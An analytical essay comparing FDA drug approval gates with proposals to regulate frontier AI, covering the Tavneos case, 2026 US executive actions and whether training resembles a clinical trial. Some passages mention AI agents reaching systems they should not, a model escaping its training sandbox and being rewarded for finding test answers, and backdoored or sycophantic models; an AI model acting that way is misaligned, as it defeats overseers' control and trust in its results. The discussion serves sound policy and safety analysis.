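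The newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills criticised Makary and Prasad for predicting a surge in drug development without citing any evidence. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior FDA officials were also uneasy about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

The FDA has gone further for treatments tailored to very small numbers of patients, such as gene editing for a rare inherited disease. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes another draft guidance, from February, on these treatments. Randomized trials may be impossible when only a handful of people have the disease, so reviewers would give more weight to whether the treatment corrects a well-understood biological cause.

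### Review times and refusals

The law gives the FDA 180 days from the filing of an application to approve it or offer the company a hearing, unless both agree to a longer period. In practice, the FDA aims to decide most applications for new active ingredients within ten months, or six for priority drugs, counted from the end of a 60-day check that the application is complete enough to review.

In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher programme meant to cut some reviews to one or two months. Companies could submit parts of an application as they finished them and would have more contact with reviewers. The agency awarded 22 vouchers, but none after Makary left. In November, McGovern (2026) wrote in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the agency had reportedly shelved the programme, although the health department said the pilot was continuing.

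When the FDA decides not to approve an application in its present form, it sends a complete response letter. The letter is easy to confuse with the "complete response" that a sponsor sends to get a clinical hold lifted. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Complete response letter to the applicant* (2012) requires the agency to describe the specific deficiencies it found. The Federal Register's *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug* (2008) explains that this single letter replaced the "approvable" and "not approvable" letters the agency had sent until 2008.

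The company can fix the problems and try again, or ask for a hearing on whether the FDA should approve the drug. If the agency issues a formal refusal, the company has 60 days to challenge it in a federal court of appeals. The judges must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, so a company has little chance of winning by rearguing the science.

### Accelerated approval and duties after approval

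Some benefits take years to appear. A trial testing whether a cancer drug extends life may have to run until many of the patients have died, whereas doctors can measure a tumour within weeks. Tumour size is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that researchers use to predict how patients will feel, function or survive.

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval based on a drug's effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, if the drug meets certain other conditions. The company still needs substantial evidence of the effect on the surrogate. It then runs a confirmatory trial, while the drug is on sale, to test whether that effect helps patients.

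Surrogates with a better record of predicting benefit can support ordinary approval. Blood pressure is one, since decades of trials have linked lower blood pressure to fewer strokes. In its June draft, the FDA prefers direct measures of benefit where feasible. Arnold & Porter wonders whether the agency now favors accelerated approval less.

The company must keep records and report harms after ordinary approval too. The FDA can require further studies, inspect factories, change the warnings on the label and police advertising. Even a trial in several thousand people may miss an injury that affects one patient in 20,000, so some evidence about any drug emerges only after it goes on sale.

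### Taking an approval back

The FDA must withdraw an approval if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe, if substantial evidence of effectiveness turns out to be lacking, or if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. It must first notify the company and offer a hearing. Only the Secretary of Health and Human Services, or an acting Secretary, can suspend an approval immediately, and only for an "imminent hazard to the public health". By contrast, a division director can impose a clinical hold by telephone.

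Tavneos shows how slow withdrawal can be. The FDA approved the drug in October 2021, based on one trial with 331 patients, for severe cases of a rare disease in which the immune system attacks blood vessels. In 2016 the agency had told the drug's maker, ChemoCentryx, that it would consider the drug only if patients taking it did better than the comparison group at week 52.

In its case for withdrawal in the Federal Register (2026), the FDA's drug centre alleges that the first analysis did not show a statistically significant advantage at week 52. Company staff who knew which treatment each patient had received then chose nine patients to have their outcomes reviewed again. The reviewing committee changed five patients on the drug from "not in sustained remission" to "sustained remission", and the result became significant. According to the FDA, the company never disclosed the original analysis.

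The agency learned of this from an expert report that shareholders filed in a lawsuit on 29 May 2025, and it demanded an explanation in July. Amgen, which had bought ChemoCentryx in 2022, confirmed the main facts in August but maintained that the data were accurate and the second look was appropriate. The FDA published its proposal to withdraw the approval on 30 April 2026, eleven months after the filing. By then doctors had also reported serious and sometimes fatal liver injuries in patients taking the drug.

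Amgen (2026) contested the proposal in a filing of 23 July, asking for a ruling in its favour or a hearing. Kansteiner (2026) reported in *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol* that the European Union withdrew its authorization in early August. The drug can stay on the US market until the company removes it or the FDA commissioner orders its removal, according to Jadhav in *FDA Seeks to Withdraw TAVNEOS After Identifying Efficacy Gaps*.

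If the FDA's account is right, five reclassified patients were enough to put an unproven drug on the market. A second trial would have made such an approval much harder. The case also explains why the standard for sale is high, since doctors prescribed the drug for years before anyone outside the company could show what had gone wrong.

### The two gates side by side

| | Testing gate (IND) | Marketing gate (NDA or BLA) |
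|---|---|---|
| If the FDA is silent | The study may start after 30 days, once an IRB has approved it | The product stays off the market |
| Who must show what | The sponsor explains why the study is reasonably safe; the FDA needs a legal ground to stop it | The applicant shows that the product is safe and effective for the use on its label |
| Evidence | Animal studies, chemistry and manufacturing data, the study plan and any earlier human results | Full reports of the human trials, including at least one adequate and well-controlled trial in the usual case, plus manufacturing data and the label |
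| People exposed | About 20 to 80 in Phase 1 and up to several thousand in Phase 3, all under observation | Anyone who gets a prescription, with no upper limit |
| How the FDA reverses a permission | A clinical hold at any time, by telephone if necessary | Notice and an offer of a hearing, except in an imminent hazard |
| How the company reverses a refusal | It answers every deficiency in the hold letter, and the FDA replies within 30 days | It resubmits the application, or seeks a hearing and then appeals to a court |

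The FDA can stop a company at either gate if information is missing. At the testing gate, it needs enough information to judge the risks of one study in a limited group of people, while marketing approval requires enough to judge whether the drug will do more good than harm for everyone who uses it as the label directs.

In 2026 the agency also tried to make the testing gate easier to pass. On 22 June it proposed a pilot in which companies would prepare a first human trial with a research institution and submit the IND in parts (FDA, 2026). The agency also clarified which manufacturing data it needs before Phase 1, because some companies had been sending more than necessary. It estimated that sending only the required data could save them 6 to 12 months.

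### Approval regulation and the incentive to test

Carpenter's original definition of approval regulation covered only the decision to market a product. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) widened the definition to include a regulator requiring a firm to test before "subsequent activities" and using the results to decide whether those activities may go ahead. Marketing is one such activity, but a regulator could also use early tests to decide whether a firm may run larger tests.

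A duty to report test results does not meet this definition. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers of powerful AI models to report certain test results to the US government, but officials could not refuse permission based on those results. Under approval regulation, a firm needs good results to get permission, so it has a reason to run the tests the way the regulator wants.

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of this arrangement. The main result Carpenter and Ezell draw from the models of Carpenter and Ting (2007) and Henry and Ottaviani (2019) is that a regulator usually wants stronger evidence before a launch than the firm does, so a firm facing a veto tests more than it otherwise would.

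In a simple example separate from those models, a product has a 30 percent chance of being good. A trial costs 5 and passes 90 percent of good products and 10 percent of bad ones. The company earns 60 from selling a good product and still earns 20 from selling a bad one, because other people bear most of the harm.

If nobody stops it, the company can expect to earn 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20 = 32 by selling the product untested. If it tests first and sells only what passes, it can expect 0.27 × 60 + 0.07 × 20 − 5 = 12.6, so it will skip the trial. If a regulator forbids the sale of anything that has not passed, the company will run the trial, because 12.6 is better than nothing.

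The veto works only if the trial costs no more than 17.6, because above that the company would abandon the product. This fits Carpenter and Ezell's argument that the main cost of this kind of regulation lies in the experiments before the decision.

The newest drugs earn the most, partly because of patents, so a company with several drugs in development also has reason to stay on good terms with the FDA. That incentive is presumably weaker for a small company that depends entirely on its first product. Carpenter notes that most of the formal models leave out repeated dealings between a company and the regulator, although two of his own include them.

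Carpenter argues that whether the additional testing is a good thing depends partly on how much the results are worth to people other than the firm, such as doctors and rival researchers.

The models also assume that the regulator sees every experiment, even if the firm starts out knowing more about its product. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a sponsor sometimes has Phase 3 records that the regulator lacks. The FDA says this happened with Tavneos. A veto gives a company a reason to test, but also a reason to hide bad results. Approval regulation therefore needs inspections and penalties for lying, among other things.

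### Why a trial needs less proof than a sale

The same product can show why the two gates need different standards. This time the values cover everyone's gains and losses, including the company's. Selling a good product is worth +100, selling a bad one is worth −200, and keeping the product off the market is worth zero.

Selling it untested is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 200 = −110, so a regulator should refuse.

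Now suppose the company runs the trial and sells the product only if it passes. There is a 27 percent chance that the product is good and passes, which adds 27. There is a 7 percent chance that it is bad and passes anyway, which subtracts 14. The trial itself subtracts another 5, so the plan is worth 27 − 14 − 5 = 8, and the product is worth testing even though nobody should sell it today.

A bad product does twice as much harm as a good one does good, so a sale makes sense only if the chance that the product is good exceeds two thirds. Meeting that threshold is marketing-level proof. Before the trial, the chance is only 30 percent. If the product passes, the chance rises to 27/34, or about 79 percent, which is enough to justify a sale.

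A regulator who demanded marketing-level proof before the trial would block it and forfeit the gain of 8. The company could not meet the demand, because the trial produces the proof. With these numbers, the trial is worth running whenever the chance that the product is good exceeds about 23 percent. The case for two standards is that this threshold is much lower than the 67 percent needed for marketing approval.

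So far the example has assumed that the trial can do no damage beyond its cost of 5. Suppose instead that a bad product has a probability q of causing a loss L that the people running the trial cannot contain. The product is bad with probability 0.7, so the expected loss during the trial is 0.7 × q × L. The gain from testing disappears once this exceeds 8.

If L is 10,000, the gain disappears when q is above about 0.00114, or one chance in 875. If L is a million, the gain disappears when q is above about one chance in 87,500. So the regulator could be nearly certain that the trial would go smoothly and still be right to forbid it.

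A larger possible loss during testing also raises the standard a product should meet before the trial. If a bad product causes an expected loss of 50 during testing, the trial is worthwhile only if the product has more than about a 47 percent chance of being good. At an expected loss of 100, that chance has to exceed about 60 percent, which is close to the standard for a sale.

The low standard at the testing gate therefore depends on the losses in testing being limited, as they are in most drug trials. A first trial may kill volunteers, but it has only a few dozen participants, and a tablet harms only the person who swallows it. Doctors begin with low doses and can stop when someone falls ill.

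A regulator could not establish such a bound by running trials and counting disasters. To be 95 percent confident that q was below one in 875, it would need to observe about 2,600 comparable trials of bad products without a disaster, and each trial would carry the risk it was trying to measure. The evidence that a trial cannot go catastrophically wrong has to come from a source other than such trials, before the trial begins.

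## Proposals to regulate AI like drugs, and which gate each one borrows

A rule modeled on drug law must specify which act needs permission, what the developer has to show, and what happens if the regulator does nothing. If only public release needs permission, the developer can first train the model, test it and use it internally, however dangerous that is. If an earlier act needs permission, the regulator has to decide with less evidence. People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually say which act should need permission but say little about the other two requirements.

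### Permission to release

"An FDA for Algorithms", a 2017 paper by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, is an early version of the idea. Tutt borrowed almost all of the marketing gate: he wanted a new federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until their makers had proved them safe and effective in trials. In a passage that the AI Now Institute reprints, he compared complex drugs to "black-box algorithms", presumably because makers often cannot predict what either will do from its contents.

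In May 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed a looser version to a Senate subcommittee. He asked for a safety review like the FDA's before a company deploys an AI system widely, and for an agency that could recall systems afterwards. He was thinking of products that reach 100 million people. If audience size triggers the review, a company could use a powerful model internally without one.

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop proposed a more detailed scheme later that year in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts. They based it on the FDA's process for the riskiest class of medical devices rather than its process for drugs. They recommended a "pre-market approval gate" for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Developers would carry the burden of proof, outside auditors would check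 their evidence, and a trial in realistic but controlled conditions might come before approval.

For critical or high-risk uses, Stein and Dunlop added a second gate for the product built on the model. A hospital's diagnostic assistant, for example, might need its own approval even if the underlying model already had one. Both gates control entry to a market, so neither matches the FDA's investigational new drug review, which controls testing.

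The Ada Lovelace Institute's description of the FDA includes the earlier gate, approval before a product "can be tested on humans". But for the corresponding stage of AI development, the Institute recommended only that regulators compel developers to give notice of large training runs and share information about them. An IND is also a notice, but the FDA can respond to it with a clinical hold. Without a waiting period and the power to stop a run, a notice only keeps the regulator informed.

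The AI Now Institute's 2024 report found that FDA-style review best fits particular applications of AI, but took no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. It described approval before sale as potentially the most powerful point at which to regulate, because a company that cannot sell without permission has a strong incentive to comply. It also observed that the FDA's power weakens once a drug is on the market, and that AI companies face no comparable approval gate.

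They also raised a problem with using marketing as the trigger for regulation. The FDA's power depends on a company wanting to market a drug, but a ban on marketing an AI product could conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. A rule about sales might be safer, but it would still need a definition of when an AI product enters commercial use, and a model that a developer uses only internally might never meet that definition.

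### Permission to develop

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified at the same hearing as Marcus and proposed oversight that would begin earlier. As quoted by the AI Now Institute, he wanted an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. The agency would also set tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as one for whether it can copy itself, and independent experts would audit the results.

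An "effort" presumably includes training, so Altman's licence requirement could stop a company before it had a model to release. But the licence is more like a bank's than an IND, because it would permit an organisation to do a kind of work, whereas an IND covers one product and the plan for testing it. Altman's product-by-product tests would come at deployment, so that part of the proposal corresponds to marketing approval.

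In "Frontier AI Regulation" (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a developer might need a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely "and potentially to develop it as well". They cited a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of respondents supported FDA-like pre-approval for certain AI systems. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal, went further, with one gate before large-scale training and another before deployment. Critics such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson thought licensing of any kind would lead to stagnation.

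### From Hassett's remark to a voluntary order

In July 2024, researchers at the AI Now Institute thought any American rule requiring approval before sale was a long way off, but in May 2026 a senior White House official proposed one on television.

The abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears of attacks on computer networks. In response, the White House was considering a system to vet similar models and protect businesses and government agencies, according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business on 6 May that models which might create vulnerabilities should reach the public only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, 2026). Hassett wanted every AI lab to go through the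 process, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was a possible reviewer, according to The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026).

Taken literally, Hassett's proposal is the marketing gate with a prior-approval rule. A developer would need permission to release a model and could not get it without proof of safety. But Hassett spoke only of safety, while the FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits for the use on the label. A general-purpose model has no label, so a reviewer asked whether it was "proven safe" would have no stated use or evidence of benefit to weigh the risks against.

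The idea was dropped before the end of the month. The technology industry and other parts of the White House opposed it, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May in front of the heads of several AI companies. Lawfare, a national security law publication, reported that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

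The order that Trump declined to sign would have set up a voluntary review, as Lawfare made clear. The compulsory part of Hassett's idea had therefore been dropped before the postponement, which Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, treated as the end of the idea. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government access to models 90 days before release. The remaining dispute was over how much the government should ask of companies that were free to refuse.

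Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. It kept many features of the May draft, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### What the June order provides

Most of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) concerns the defence of government computer systems. Section 3 deals with frontier models and gives agencies 60 days to set up two things.

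One is a classified process for benchmarking how good AI models are at cyber operations. Officials choose a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting others, decides whether a model is above it. Any model above it is a "covered frontier model". The label is based on what the model can do, not on a finding that it is unsafe, and the order attaches no duty or restriction to it.

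The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. It can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. Partners get early access so that the people who run critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before a model with dangerous skills becomes widely available.

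The order therefore counts its 30 days back from a limited release. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) correctly described the review as taking place before a model's public release, but left out the limited release in between. If the partners get the model some weeks before the public, officials will have seen it earlier than a news reader would assume.

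Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, cited this clause against fears that the order could grow into an "FDA for AI". NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quotes him as saying that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing system. That overstates the clause, which states only that Section 3 does not authorise such a system, and this is weaker than a ban. Congress could still create a licensing requirement without changing the order.

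The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order defines a covered model only by a threshold that officials are to set, and that it provides no new money. The paper warned that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers stayed out, if officials defined covered models narrowly, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. It also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give a federal standards agency access to major models before and after public release.

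### The same thirty days, put to different uses

The order's 30-day period and the 30 days a sponsor waits after filing an IND have little in common except their length. That shared length can make the order look like a testing gate for AI.

The IND period is normally a minimum wait, whereas the order's "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that gave officials three days would still be within it. If the FDA does not respond during the IND period, the sponsor gains the right to start its trial, but an AI developer already has the right to release its model, whether or not the government responds or even knows that the model exists.

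The order also has an advantage in where its evidence comes from. FDA reviewers of an IND read the sponsor's own account of its drug, whereas officials acting under the order get the model itself and can run their own tests. Hiding a bad result, as the FDA alleges happened with Tavneos, would be harder when the government can repeat the experiment. But those tests cover cyber capabilities, and the benchmarks are secret. The FDA publishes what it expects from an IND, so a sponsor can prepare for the review. An AI developer will learn its model's results only if officials decide to share them.

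The most important difference appears when the reviewers find a problem. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 September, and its engineers start using it for their work the same day. The company plans to give the model to selected partners on 1 November and to the public on 1 December. The company takes part in the framework and gives officials access on 2 October, a month after its engineers started using the model. On 20 October the officials discover that the model can break into a common type of control system used in power stations.

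The officials can warn the company, which may well listen, but the order does not let them postpone the 1 November release or tell the engineers to stop. If the company had needed something like an IND before internal use, and had filed on 1 September, the engineers could not have started until 1 October. Officials working at the same speed would have made their discovery on 19 September and could have ordered a hold.

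In drug law, the order's framework probably most resembles the optional meeting that a sponsor can request at the end of Phase 2, rather than either gate. Unlike a drug sponsor, though, an AI developer faces no later decision on sales, so it needs other reasons to take part. The Congressional Research Service expected participants to gain closer cooperation on security, but also to face more probing questions about how they build and train their models. A developer might also want to stay on good terms with a government that, in the same year, required Anthropic to suspend access to a model.

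Members of Congress have proposed firmer rules, including a 2025 bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. The bill would still tie the requirement to deployment, and a required evaluation is a gate only if a bad result can stop the launch.

### The September accord

The administration's next step relied on the companies to check themselves. On 29 September, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general). *AISN #83*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

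According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 December the leaders of the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the nonbinding accord's goals. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

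Drug law also relies on people outside the government, but it lets an institutional review board veto a trial. When an auditor hired under a nonbinding accord objects to a release, the company decides how to respond.

Outside auditors may still find problems that a company's own staff missed or preferred not to report, and their work could give a future regulator evidence. The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A legal duty to hire an auditor would go beyond what exists now, but it would resemble drug approval only if a later step, such as release, depended on the auditor's findings.

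### Hinton's proposal

A week after the accord, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, called for the kind of mandatory approval that the White House had dropped. *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) was one of many reports on his proposal.

iFeng's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) reports Hinton's argument on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* that a company must convince the FDA before it can put a new drug on the market. This takes a great deal of work and costs something like a billion dollars, and he thought AI companies should face at least that much. Most of the cost of drug approval pays for experiments, so Hinton was in effect asking AI companies to do far more testing before release, with a regulator to judge the results.

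Hinton had come across the idea at a closed briefing for US senators, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), another Chinese account. He came away slightly more hopeful about politics, though he recognised that the senators who attended were the ones already worried about AI. He did not want to halt development, and saw regulation as a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. He guessed that only a year or two might remain to prepare. The FDA's standard review of a new drug takes ten months, so an agency that Congress has yet to create would have to work on a very different timetable.

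### How far the marketing gate dominates

The table sets out what each proposal would require. Where its author left the default unstated, the entry gives the natural reading.

| Proposal | Act that needs permission | If the government does nothing | What the developer must show | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutt, 2017 | Selling certain algorithms | They stay off the market | Safety and effectiveness, in trials | Marketing |
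| Marcus, 2023 | Wide deployment | Deployment waits | Safety, in a review like the FDA's | Marketing |
| Altman, 2023 | Any effort above a set level of capability | The effort has no licence | Compliance with safety standards, and test results before deployment | Marketing, plus a licence for the developer |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023 | Putting a foundation model on the market | It stays off the market | Evidence of safety, checked by outside auditors | Marketing, plus notice of large training runs |
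| Hassett, May 2026 | Release | Release waits | That the model is "proven safe" | Marketing |
| Executive order, June 2026 | None | The developer may go ahead | Nothing | Neither |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None | The developer may go ahead | Nothing to the government | Neither |
| Hinton, October 2026 | Release | Release waits | Enough evidence of safety to convince a regulator | Marketing |

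Among proposals to regulate AI like drugs, most of those that would require permission borrow only the marketing gate. The proposals by Altman and by Anderljung and colleagues are partial exceptions, and *Certified Safe* is a full one. The two measures that the US government adopted in 2026 require no permission at any stage.

There is a reasonable case for starting with release, when a model reaches the most people. The Ada Lovelace Institute called it "the most obvious point at which risks can proliferate". The regulator would also have a finished model to examine, which it would not have when ruling on a training run.

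From 1938 to 1962, the United States regulated drugs with roughly a marketing gate and no testing gate, which left the FDA unable to tell who was already taking thalidomide. A regulator that first encountered an AI model at release would similarly be unable to tell what the developer had done with it before then.

Without the earlier gate, the decision on release would also be weaker. Because of the IND, the FDA knows in advance which studies to expect results from. An AI regulator with power only over release would have to rely on tests the developer had designed and run alone, or start its own tests only when the company was ready to launch.

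Hinton's account of the danger fits this objection better than it fits his proposal. When the podcast's host asked whether a model too dangerous to release might get out by itself, he answered that a stored model file does nothing. According to Huxiu, he said the risk begins when the company runs the model to test it, because safety then depends entirely on whether the closed environment holds. iFeng reported that OpenAI had recently shelved its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions. Requiring approval for release would have made little difference in that case, because the company had already decided against release and had learned of the problem by running the model.

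## Whether training an AI model resembles a clinical trial

A developer has to train a model before it can test or use it, so a gate before training would be the earliest of all. The case for one has three steps:

1. Drug law requires permission before the first act that exposes people to a poorly understood hazard.
2. Training a frontier model is such an act.
3. So a developer should need permission similar to an IND before it trains a frontier model.

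The argument moves from what the law requires of drug companies to what it should require of AI developers, so it works only if the reason for the drug rule also applies to AI.

An IND is required because a clinical trial exposes people to a new drug, but the rule covers only experiments on people, not accidental exposure. A chemist who makes a new compound may inhale some of it, and an animal handler may prick a finger on a syringe. Neither accident requires an IND. Other laws, such as those on workplace safety, apply instead. If training an AI model exposes anyone to danger, that exposure is usually accidental too.

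### Making a compound needs no IND

A simple objection to the second step is that training resembles making a compound. A chemist combines ingredients to get a substance, and a developer runs an algorithm over data to get weights. In both cases, nobody yet knows what the product can do, and nobody has given it to a person.

Drug law imposes very few requirements at this stage. Under section 312.2 of the rules in the eCFR, a drug meant only for test-tube or laboratory animal studies needs no IND if the company ships it in compliance with section 312.160, which mostly covers labels and records. The package must carry a caution that ends "Not for use in humans." The shipper must take care to confirm that the recipient regularly does this kind of research and will use the drug for nothing else. It must record who received each shipment, when and how much, keep the records for two years and show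 them to the FDA on request. When the research ends, the shipper must get the unused drug back or authorize another disposal method that does not expose people to it, including through animals raised for food.

The company does not have to file anything with the FDA or wait for a reply. The FDA can end the authorization to ship if the research is unsafe or is not genuine science, but it must first invite the shipper to correct the problem and, if that fails, offer a hearing. The section applies only to shipping, so a company that makes a compound and gives it to its own rats in the same building has no duties under it.

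An AI rule on this pattern would barely restrict training. A developer that kept its weights to itself would have no obligations, while one that sent them to an outside laboratory for testing would have to label them, check the recipient, keep a record and make sure the laboratory deleted its copy afterwards.

The second part of the objection is that no model exists to examine before a training run, so a regulator would have to judge a plan for making one. FDA reviewers reading an IND, by contrast, have toxicology results for a substance that already exists.

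### What a shelved compound lacks

Carpenter and Ezell point out that drugs that fail to reach the market sit on a shelf, with little risk that somebody will seize and repurpose them. They see far fewer barriers to the unsafe use of an unreleased AI model, since little apart from computer security and intellectual property law seems to stop others from stealing the weights or developing a similar model.

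To hurt many people with a stolen gram of an experimental compound, a thief would have to work out how to manufacture more and then get people to take it. A thief who copies a model's weights can make more copies for almost nothing, and the developer, which still has its own copy, may not notice the theft. The thief can also retrain the model to remove the developer's safeguards. But running a large model takes many specialised chips, so the most worrying thieves are governments and other groups with plenty of hardware.

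This answers the comparison with a compound well, but it doesn't show that training in particular should need permission. The danger of theft begins when the developer has weights worth stealing and lasts until it deletes them, which may be years after training ends. Carpenter and Ezell ask, but don't decide, whether developers should need approval for large training runs, for some later modifications, or for operating the large datacenters that train and store regulated models. If theft is the main concern, requiring approval for datacenters looks like the best of these options, because the security of the weights depends on where the developer keeps them.

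Reinforcement learning provides a different reply to the objection. In pretraining, the algorithm scores the model's predictions and discards them, so they have little way to affect anything outside training. During reinforcement learning, the model is already running code. Unlike a drug compound on a shelf, it can affect other systems before its training is finished if the closed environment around it has a gap.

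Even a very small gap could matter, because the model makes so many attempts. If a run includes 10 million attempts at tasks, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting an outside system, the chance that at least one does is about 1 percent. If each attempt's chance is one in 100 million, the total chance is nearly 10 percent.

This calculation treats the attempts as independent and the odds as fixed, which may be too optimistic. A model that gets out of the closed environment during one attempt might earn a high score, for instance by finding the answers to its test on the internet. The algorithm would then make that behaviour more likely in later attempts.

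*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports cases involving financial, medical and government data in which AI agents got into places they should not have. These cases are not evidence about training in particular.

The claim that training exposes people to a hazard is therefore weak for pretraining, as long as the weights are secure, and stronger for reinforcement learning with software tools. Even then, training differs from a clinical trial, which deliberately exposes people to a drug after researchers have identified them and obtained their consent. An AI model that escaped its training environment could harm people nobody had identified in advance, so nobody could ask for their consent or monitor them for early signs of harm.

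The difference makes the IND a poorer model for AI, but it does not weaken the case for requiring some form of permission. A low standard of proof for permission to test makes sense only when the test can do limited harm, as in a drug trial, and the harm from a training accident might not be limited in that way.

### What would stand in for animal studies

A regulator ruling on a training run in advance would need evidence about a model that did not yet exist. For drugs, animal studies provide evidence before human trials, helping researchers choose a first dose and identify which organs to monitor. These studies can mislead, as they did with thalidomide, but a first trial starts with low doses, so researchers may discover a mistake before it hurts many people.

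Before a large run, a developer could train much smaller models by the same method and extrapolate from the results. This works well for one quantity, the model's loss, which measures its average error in predicting the next fragment of text. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that loss falls as a power law as developers increase the number of weights, the data or the computing power. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by the same percentage. If that percentage is 11, a hundredfold increase cuts the loss by about 21 percent, which the developer can calculate before paying for the large run.

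A regulator cares less about a model's average error, or loss, than about particular abilities, such as breaking into a computer network. Loss is a poor measure of these abilities. If only one fragment of text in a million concerns network attacks, a model could become expert in them with no visible change in its loss.

Abilities can also appear suddenly. If an attack has 20 steps and all of them must succeed, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the attack about 1 percent of the time. The completion rate rises to 12 percent at 90 percent per step, 36 percent at 95 percent, and 82 percent at 99 percent. The model improves steadily at the individual steps, but a tester who measures only completed attacks would see almost no successes and then a rapid rise.

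Researchers disagree about whether all such jumps are real or some result from how tests are scored. The distinction may not matter much to a regulator, since tests on smaller models would have given little warning either way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the usual extrapolation fails for individual capabilities because of sudden transitions during training.

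According to the survey, Snell and colleagues developed a method in 2024 that uses only small models to predict whether an ability will emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. The method gives the small models extra training on the relevant task.

When Snell and colleagues published their method, the computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and developers were releasing a new generation every one to two years. The method's fourfold range could therefore cover only about one year's growth. A developer could extend that range by building up to the large run in stages, each using four times the computing power of the one before. The stages would resemble the gradual increase of doses in a Phase 1 trial. Together, the smaller runs would use at most a third as much computing power as the large run, because 1/4 + 1/16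 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3. But the method works only for abilities that somebody has thought to test.

Models trained with similar amounts of computing power can also differ widely in reasoning and in following instructions, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes. Much depends on the choice of data and on post-training, so a forecast based on pretraining alone may miss abilities that the developer adds later.

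Predicting whether a model will behave safely is harder still. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* collects earlier findings in which larger models were safer in some ways and less safe in others. Larger models were more likely to flatter their users and easier to corrupt with a few bad training examples. Hidden behaviours that researchers had planted were hardest to remove from the largest models. But among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to provoke into bad answers. In another study, a model's resistance to tricks for getting around its safeguards had no relation to size, within families ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion weights. Toxicologists can at least correct for body size when they extrapolate from rats to humans, but the right correction for AI apparently depends on which kind of bad behaviour the regulator is assessing.

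Tests of the developer's previous model are probably the most useful evidence available before a training run. If that model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, a regulator should assume that the next one can too, unless the developer has done something to prevent it. But these tests only suggest the minimum the next model will be able to do. It may pass a test that the previous model failed by a wide margin.

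Better warnings may come once training is under way. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined copies of small models saved at several points in training. It tracked a simple ability, continuing a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. A component inside the models that helps with this copying developed one saved copy earlier than the ability, which then appeared abruptly. The ability did not come first in any of the model families.

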